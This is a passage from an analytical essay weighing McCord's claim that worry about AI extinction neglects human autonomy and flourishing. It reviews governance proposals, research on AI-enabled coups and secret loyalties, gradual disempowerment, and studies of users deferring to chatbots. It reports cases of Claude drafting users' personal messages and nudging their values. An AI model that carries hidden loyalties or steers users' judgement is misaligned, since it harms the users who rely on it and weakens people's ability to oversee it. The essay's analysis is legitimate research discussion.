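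This sounds much like McCord, but the American government has other motives. It wants the United States to remain dominant in technology and doesn't want Russia and China to shape global standards, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* also attributes the policy to the administration's race against China. A government can refuse to share control with the United Nations and still gather a great deal of power at home. The administration's objection to global standards doesn't rule out all cooperation, since a State Department official saw some value in coordinating on what Nextgov's headline calls "real-world harms".

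Other proposals go much further than red lines. In *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Mattila interviewed the computer scientist David Krueger, who thinks human extinction is more likely than not unless governments change course. Krueger wants "enforceable, international limits on AI capabilities", with the United States and China doing most of the enforcing. He suggests that the most robust way to end the race would be to stop making advanced AI chips. These measures would give two governments a veto over a technology the whole world wants, and would end many harmless experiments along with the dangerous ones. McCord's Hayekian objection is far stronger against these measures than against the red lines.

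Still, enforcing a ban on chips wouldn't require people to wear cameras around their necks. Developers train the most advanced AI systems on huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make. Inspectors could monitor those factories and the largest data centres without monitoring people's homes. In this respect AI differs from the easy nukes in Bostrom's example, which need only glass, metal and a battery.

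That may change if better methods let a small group train a dangerous system on ordinary computers. Enforcing the same limit would then mean inspecting ordinary computers, and McCord's second step would look much stronger. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 research agenda, lists among its open questions how to avoid authoritarianism and how little intervention in other countries, such as AI surveillance, would keep the world stable. It then suggests, in a clear example of what worries McCord, that if an American national project succeeded, people could leave the second question to future superintelligent systems.

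Past treaties give some reason to think that countries can ban dangerous things without a world state. The Global Call for AI Red Lines cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. It also lists the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, but that treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it for years. People who believe that one violation could kill everyone will therefore want stronger inspections than most arms treaties have. McCord is right that their fear pushes towards centralised control, but inspecting data centres requires far less central power than governing the world.

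### Would a race keep power dispersed?

McCord's charge also seems to assume that power will stay spread out if nobody imposes limits. Many people who worry about AI catastrophe doubt this. One is Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. In *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (Greenberg and Bourgon, 2026), he said that a superintelligence its owner could control would probably give that owner a decisive advantage over everyone else in the world. He described this concentration of power as a concern separate from extinction. Yoshua Bengio raised the same danger at the Security Council meeting where the United States rejected global governance.

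Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, explain how a small group might seize power even in an established democracy. Today's dictators still need soldiers to fight for them and civil servants to carry out their orders, as *AI-enabled coups* points out, and those people can refuse. A leader who could replace them with AI systems would no longer need their consent. The report identifies three particular dangers:

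- AI systems could be loyal to one leader instead of to the law.
- Somebody could build in a secret loyalty that others would struggle to detect.
- A few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves and use them for weapons design, strategy or hacking.

The third danger bears most directly on McCord's argument. In an unrestrained race, one company or country may pull far ahead, and Davidson and colleagues treat concentration, both between AI projects and within the leading ones, as a risk factor for coups. A treaty that stopped everyone short of superintelligence could therefore leave power more dispersed than a race that somebody wins. A single national AI project, which some people favour on safety grounds, could concentrate power by giving very few people control of the best systems.

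The report's remedies would mostly spread power out. Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to check their best systems for secret loyalties and share them with several outside groups. They want governments to buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier and to accept rules on their own use of it. McCord would probably welcome most of this. But a leading company has little reason to share its best systems voluntarily, so keeping AI decentralised may require a government strong enough to force it to share.

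## Does concern about extinction neglect human flourishing?

McCord thinks concern about extinction does neglect human flourishing, because the harm he worries about most doesn't kill anyone. He argues that people who keep asking AI what to do will lose the habit of deciding how to live, and that a country full of such people couldn't govern itself. This could happen even if the AI worked perfectly and everyone kept their legal rights.

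### How people could lose the habit of deciding

McCord's usual example is the "Claude boys". The Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* traces them to a joke posted on X in late 2024 about high-school students who carry Anthropic's chatbot everywhere and constantly ask it what to do. Hundreds of people online took up the role. McCord writes that they "genuinely performed" it, which could mean that they obeyed a chatbot or only that they kept the joke going. By the time McCord interviewed Jack Clark in May 2026, in a conversation the Cosmos Institute published, the story had grown into one about "a group of 13-year-old boys" who did what Claude told them from morning to night. Johnathan Bi has a better example, since he knows the person. He describes a very clever friend who has ChatGPT plan his day, choose his restaurants and tell him what to text women on dating apps,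 because its advice has become good.

McCord told Green that the habit starts with harmless questions. Suppose a teenager asks an AI what to have for breakfast, then what a friend meant by a curt message, then whether to stay friends. The answers are usually sensible and thinking is hard, so he keeps asking. He gets less practice at judging people, so the AI's judgement looks even better next to his own, and he has more reason to defer to it. In the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, McCord calls this a ratchet. The suggestions the teenager accepts also shape his tastes, so later suggestions fit him better and he concludes that the AI knows what he really wants.

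In McCord's terms, the teenager has gained agency, the ability to get what he wants, but lost autonomy, the ability to decide what to want. The Cosmos Institute's *Autonomy or Empire* defines autonomy as a "cultivated capacity to deliberate well about how to live", learn from experience and act on one's own judgement among others who can do the same. McCord compares it to a muscle, as John Stuart Mill did in *On Liberty*. He told Green that he doesn't much mind being a bad navigator, but losing the ability to deliberate about his ends would threaten everything else he cares about.

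He gives two reasons why this would damage self-government. People who have never developed a moral sense need officials to tell them what to do, or else they exploit one another. They are also easy to manipulate, because someone who has deferred to an honest system for years will struggle to notice when it stops being honest.

McCord takes much of this from Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer who toured the United States in the 1830s. Tocqueville feared a mild "tutelary power" that would look after people so thoroughly that they never grew up. The Cosmos Institute's *Greatness and the Machine* pairs this with his fear of conformity, in which people censor themselves until dissent disappears. Tocqueville thought citizens of a democracy stop deferring to an upper class but can't work out every question alone, so they rely on something impersonal, such as public opinion. McCord adds algorithms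 as another example. If millions of people consult the same few AI systems, which seem neutral because no particular person is speaking, they may come to think alike and forget that other answers exist.

An AI could also do the opposite, by showing someone arguments that nobody in his town would make. And people were tempted to let others think for them long before AI. Kim's *Reflections from Aspen Institute's Socrates Seminar* describes a discussion McCord moderated that started from Kant's complaint that people find this convenient. Priests, parents and newspapers have all done people's thinking for them. AI differs because people can ask it about any subject, at any time of day, almost as often as they like.

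### Goods that nobody can hand over

McCord also argues that even perfect advice couldn't supply a good life. He told Green that love, family, creative work and the pursuit of wisdom "can't be given to you on a platter". The argument comes from Aristotle. In *Tool or Tyrant*, McCord separates goods that people want for their own sake from goods that are only useful, and says that the first kind are activities. An AI can give you a wise answer without making you wise, just as a taxi can carry you along the whole course of a marathon without your having run it.

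This seems right, but it doesn't show that taking advice is harmful. Clark told McCord that he once gave Claude his writing about a tense relationship with his father, and Claude told him to stop discussing it and go see his father. Another time, when he felt depressed, it told him to go to an art show with friends. In both cases Claude directed him towards the goods on McCord's list. Clark thinks the advice worked because he had already thought hard about his life on his own. He worries about people who have no diary or other private habit of reflection, and so come to know themselves only through an AI.

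In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), Philipp Koralus argues that people risk losing their autonomy if they use AI tools that make them much more effective, but may lose faith in their own agency if they refuse, especially if their competitors use the tools. Koralus and McCord both favour AI that asks questions and raises counterarguments, so that people still have to reach conclusions themselves.

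### Who wants to hand moral reasoning to AI?

McCord told Green that "very serious philosophers", "especially effective altruists", would have people outsource their moral reasoning, but he named none of them. In the Claude essay he builds the case himself from four arguments that "a proponent might make": people care too little about large numbers and the distant future; their moral intuitions are unreliable because they evolved for life in small tribes; they fail to coordinate on problems such as climate change; and they often fail to get even what they want for themselves. If an AI did better on all four, refusing to obey it might look negligent.

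The only effective altruist McCord quotes is MacAskill, who wrote that we have "almost no idea what the best feasible futures look like". MacAskill was admitting ignorance there, not proposing that anyone obey a machine. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he discusses a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would debate its values before committing to any of them. That would require people to deliberate more than they do now.

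McCord could have made a stronger case by quoting Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposes a "principle of epistemic deference", which holds that we should defer to a superintelligence's opinion "whenever feasible" because its beliefs would probably be truer than ours on most topics. Ten years earlier, Yudkowsky had proposed an AI that would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and then act on the wishes that converged. Both men were asking what goals to give a superintelligence, and both wanted to avoid permanently building today's moral mistakes into it. Neither suggested that people consult a chatbot about personal decisions such as whom to marry. But their proposals would still leave a great deal of moral reasoning to a machine, so McCord's charge fits these two founders of the case for AI risk much better than it fits effective altruists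 in general.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who isn't known as an effective altruist, comes closer to defending everyday guidance by AI. In *Brave New World* (2025), he argues that "choice engines" could help consumers who lack information or make predictable mistakes, such as ignoring costs they will bear later. He thinks the engines can preserve autonomy and insists on a high degree of freedom of choice, but he allows that they might sometimes require people to take account of harm to others.

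McCord replies that a right to opt out is of little use to someone who can no longer judge when to use it. He also asks who decides what counts as a mistake. If a man eats ice cream at ten every night, an engine has to treat this either as a failure of self-control or as something he enjoys, and either choice implies a judgement about how he should live. The second reply is stronger because it holds even if people never lose the ability to judge for themselves.

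### What the measurements show

McCord's figures for how much of life algorithms already control don't agree. In Big Think's *3 steps to align AI with the ancient philosophy of human flourishing*, he says that algorithms mediate 20% of people's "discretionary time", but he told Green that AI mediates 20% of "waking human life". For someone who is awake for sixteen hours a day and has five of them free, the first figure means one hour and the second more than three. He gives no source for either, and an hour of watching recommended videos is weak evidence of whether people have stopped deliberating.

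*Brave New Nudge* cites three studies from 2025. The most useful is by Bastani and colleagues, who gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. McCord predicts this pattern, in which help improves the work but weakens the skill. But Bastani and colleagues also tested a version that gave hints, written with teachers' input, instead of answers, and it removed most of the harm. The effect therefore depended on the tool's design, which supports McCord's case for AI that makes people think and counts against the idea that decline is inevitable.

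In the second study, Becker and colleagues found that AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower. McCord writes that the programmers believed they were 24% faster, but that was their forecast before they started, and afterwards they estimated a gain of about 20%. Both estimates were badly wrong, but the programmers were using tools from early 2025, and the study measured speed. In the third, Fernandes and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI were worse at judging how well they had done with its help. None of the three studies examined how people decide how to live.

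Surveys are more relevant to McCord's subject. Gallup asked more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries about AI, according to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Gallup found that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, but lonely people may be more likely to seek company from AI. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. The 68% includes people who asked for advice once and ignored it, so the figure doesn't show that anyone has lost their autonomy.

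*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025) classified more than a million conversations. About half of the messages asked for information or advice, but only 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection. That small share still amounts to many messages because the total is so large, but most of the conversations look nothing like a Claude boy's.

The best evidence so far is *Who's in Charge?* (2026), in which Sharma, McCain, Douglas and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for exchanges that might lead users to believe false things, adopt value judgements that weren't their own, or act against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but the rate was much higher when people discussed relationships and how to live. In some conversations Claude wrote an entire personal message,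 and the user seemed to send it word for word. The problem became more common over time, and users rated these conversations higher than others, as McCord's ratchet would lead us to expect.

However, the researchers measured only the potential for harm within a conversation, not whether users became worse at making decisions alone. The Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* distinguishes technology that offers options for people to consider from technology that carries out decisions for them. Someone might consult an AI fifty times a day and still make up his own mind. To find out whether people do, researchers would have to follow them for months and then watch them make hard choices without help. McCord asked Clark whether Claude makes people better thinkers when they aren't using it. Clark mentioned a project in which Claude had interviewed 80,000 people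 about their hopes and fears. He thought the interviews must have made them reflect, but said that Anthropic hadn't measured the effect.

### Does the money show neglect?

McCord supports the charge of neglect with financial figures. In his Cosmos Institute essay, he puts the pessimist cluster at $883 million over ten years, which he later raised to about $1.5 billion to account for unreported gifts. These totals average about $88 million and $150 million a year. He calls the measure "total economic activity", a broader term than donations. If it covers both what organisations receive and what they spend, a grant that passes through two of them could be counted twice.

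It's also hard to say how much of the money pays for work on extinction. McCord names Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, as a major backer. It has given away more than $4 billion, much of it for causes such as preventing malaria. McCord's total is too small to include all of that, so he must have left some grants out, and his total depends heavily on which ones.

Even an exact figure would show only that pessimists have more money than other schools of thought about AI. To show that flourishing is neglected, McCord would also need to count the money spent on flourishing, and that is a lot. Donors have put more than $40 million into the Global Flourishing Study alone, which follows over 200,000 people in 22 countries. Most of what families and governments spend on schools, music and parks is also meant to help people live well.

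McCord's narrower complaint that very little money goes to studying how people can flourish alongside AI is more believable. His institute's small grants probably come to less than $1 million a year. But worry about extinction may not be the cause of this shortage. Technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, and they have a commercial reason to want people to use it as much as possible.

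### How existential-risk writers reply

The simplest reply is that people have to be alive to flourish. McCord accepts this, but it leaves open how to divide effort between preventing extinction and protecting other goods. Existential-risk writers can also point out that Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers a permanent loss of human agency, though for years most writing on AI risk focused on sudden takeover by a superintelligence.

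That has changed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose control without any AI seizing it. It was published eight months before Bi introduced McCord in September 2025 and said that handing over decisions was the danger "no one is talking about". It argues that governments, economies and cultures have served people partly because they needed people. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to educate them and listen to them. If AI does most of the work, that reason weakens, much as it does in countries that live off oil. People could lose influence over every major institution at once, and might never get it back. Co-author David Krueger wants enforceable limits on AI. Two others, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, later worked on the study of Claude conversations, so researchers who worry about existential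 risk have helped produce the best evidence for McCord's concern.

MacAskill, whom McCord called effective altruism's "chief theorist", has gone further and now makes a version of McCord's complaint. In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, he separates the chance that humanity survives from how good the future will be if it does. Suppose the chance of survival is 80%, and a typical surviving future would be 10% as good as the best one we could achieve. The expected value is then 80% of 10%, or 8% of the best possible. Removing every risk of extinction would raise it to 10%, but making surviving futures twice as good would raise it to 16%. MacAskill thinks humanity is doing much better on survival than on flourishing, and that flourishing gets too little attention.

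They mean different things by flourishing, however. MacAskill gives a whole future a score, but McCord objects to putting love, courage and devotion on one scale. McCord also thinks that directing one's own life is part of what makes it good, so he wouldn't accept a high-scoring future in which AI made everybody's choices well. Kulveit and colleagues fear that institutions will stop depending on people, which could happen even if people still thought for themselves. McCord fears that people will lose the ability to think for themselves, even if governments still do exactly what voters ask.

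They also disagree about urgency. If Christiano is right about how soon an AI takeover could happen, preventing it should come before reforming how people use chatbots. A society can also recover from bad habits, but not from extinction. *You Are Not a Function*, from McCord's Cosmos Institute, supports this point by describing how Wilhelm von Humboldt redesigned Prussian education after Napoleon had crushed the country, when most people only wanted more officers and administrators. McCord would answer that the ratchet makes recovery harder each year, because each generation has to learn good judgement from people who already have it.

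The two concerns also overlap in practice. Keeping AI under control requires people who can tell when it is wrong and are willing to overrule it. If officials and engineers get used to accepting its advice, they will be less able and less willing to do this, which makes a takeover easier. McCord could therefore argue that anyone who fears extinction should care about autonomy, and this would be a stronger argument than his count of grants.

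### Does McCord know what flourishing is?

R. J. Snell doubts that McCord can tell a like-minded donor what to fund. Snell argues in The New Atlantis that McCord's umpire has no definite idea of what is good for human beings. He says reading great books won't supply one, because the books disagree and a reader with no tradition to help weigh them may end up a relativist.

McCord had given part of an answer in *Tool or Tyrant*, his remarks in Athens in June 2024, a few months before Snell's essay came out. He said there that the best things in life are activities that use our "social, rational, poetic, and bodily energies". But he added that this needn't depend on "natural" teleology, the idea that human beings have a built-in purpose. Snell thinks ethics requires such a purpose.

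By 2026 McCord had a fuller account. In *You Are Not a Function* he adopts Humboldt's ideal of *Bildung*, the free and harmonious development of a person's powers through encounters with things that resist them, such as a hard problem or a gifted teacher. This is a definite view of the good, and it implies that a comfortable life of following instructions is bad even for someone who enjoys it. A neutral umpire couldn't make that judgment, so Snell's description no longer fits McCord.

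Part of Snell's objection still holds, because McCord also says that *Bildung* "cannot be specified in advance". People have many powers, including a talent for deceiving others, and McCord needs a way to say which to develop. The definition in *Autonomy or Empire* helps a little, since it requires people to recognise the same capacity in others, which a swindler doesn't do. But it also requires them to deliberate "well", and Snell would ask what standard they should be judged by.

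The difficulty shows in the case of a monk who, after years of thinking about how to live, vows to obey an abbot. He has autonomy if that means choosing one's own ends, but he may be giving it up if it means continuing to exercise one's judgement. The same might be true of a thoughtful adult who decides to let Claude plan her days. Snell's tradition can distinguish the two cases by whether the abbot and Claude lead people towards what is truly good for them. McCord could say that the monk's obedience takes effort and changes who he is, while relying on Claude mostly saves the adult trouble, but he would then be ranking ways of life more openly than he usually does.

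Snell's view also has a problem, because he admits that the Aristotelian tradition won't persuade everyone, and companies build AI for people of every faith and none. Designing a chatbot around one full account of the good life would impose that account on hundreds of millions of people who never chose it. People from many traditions could accept McCord's thinner ideal, which requires only that they keep the ability to choose, but it gives them less help in choosing.
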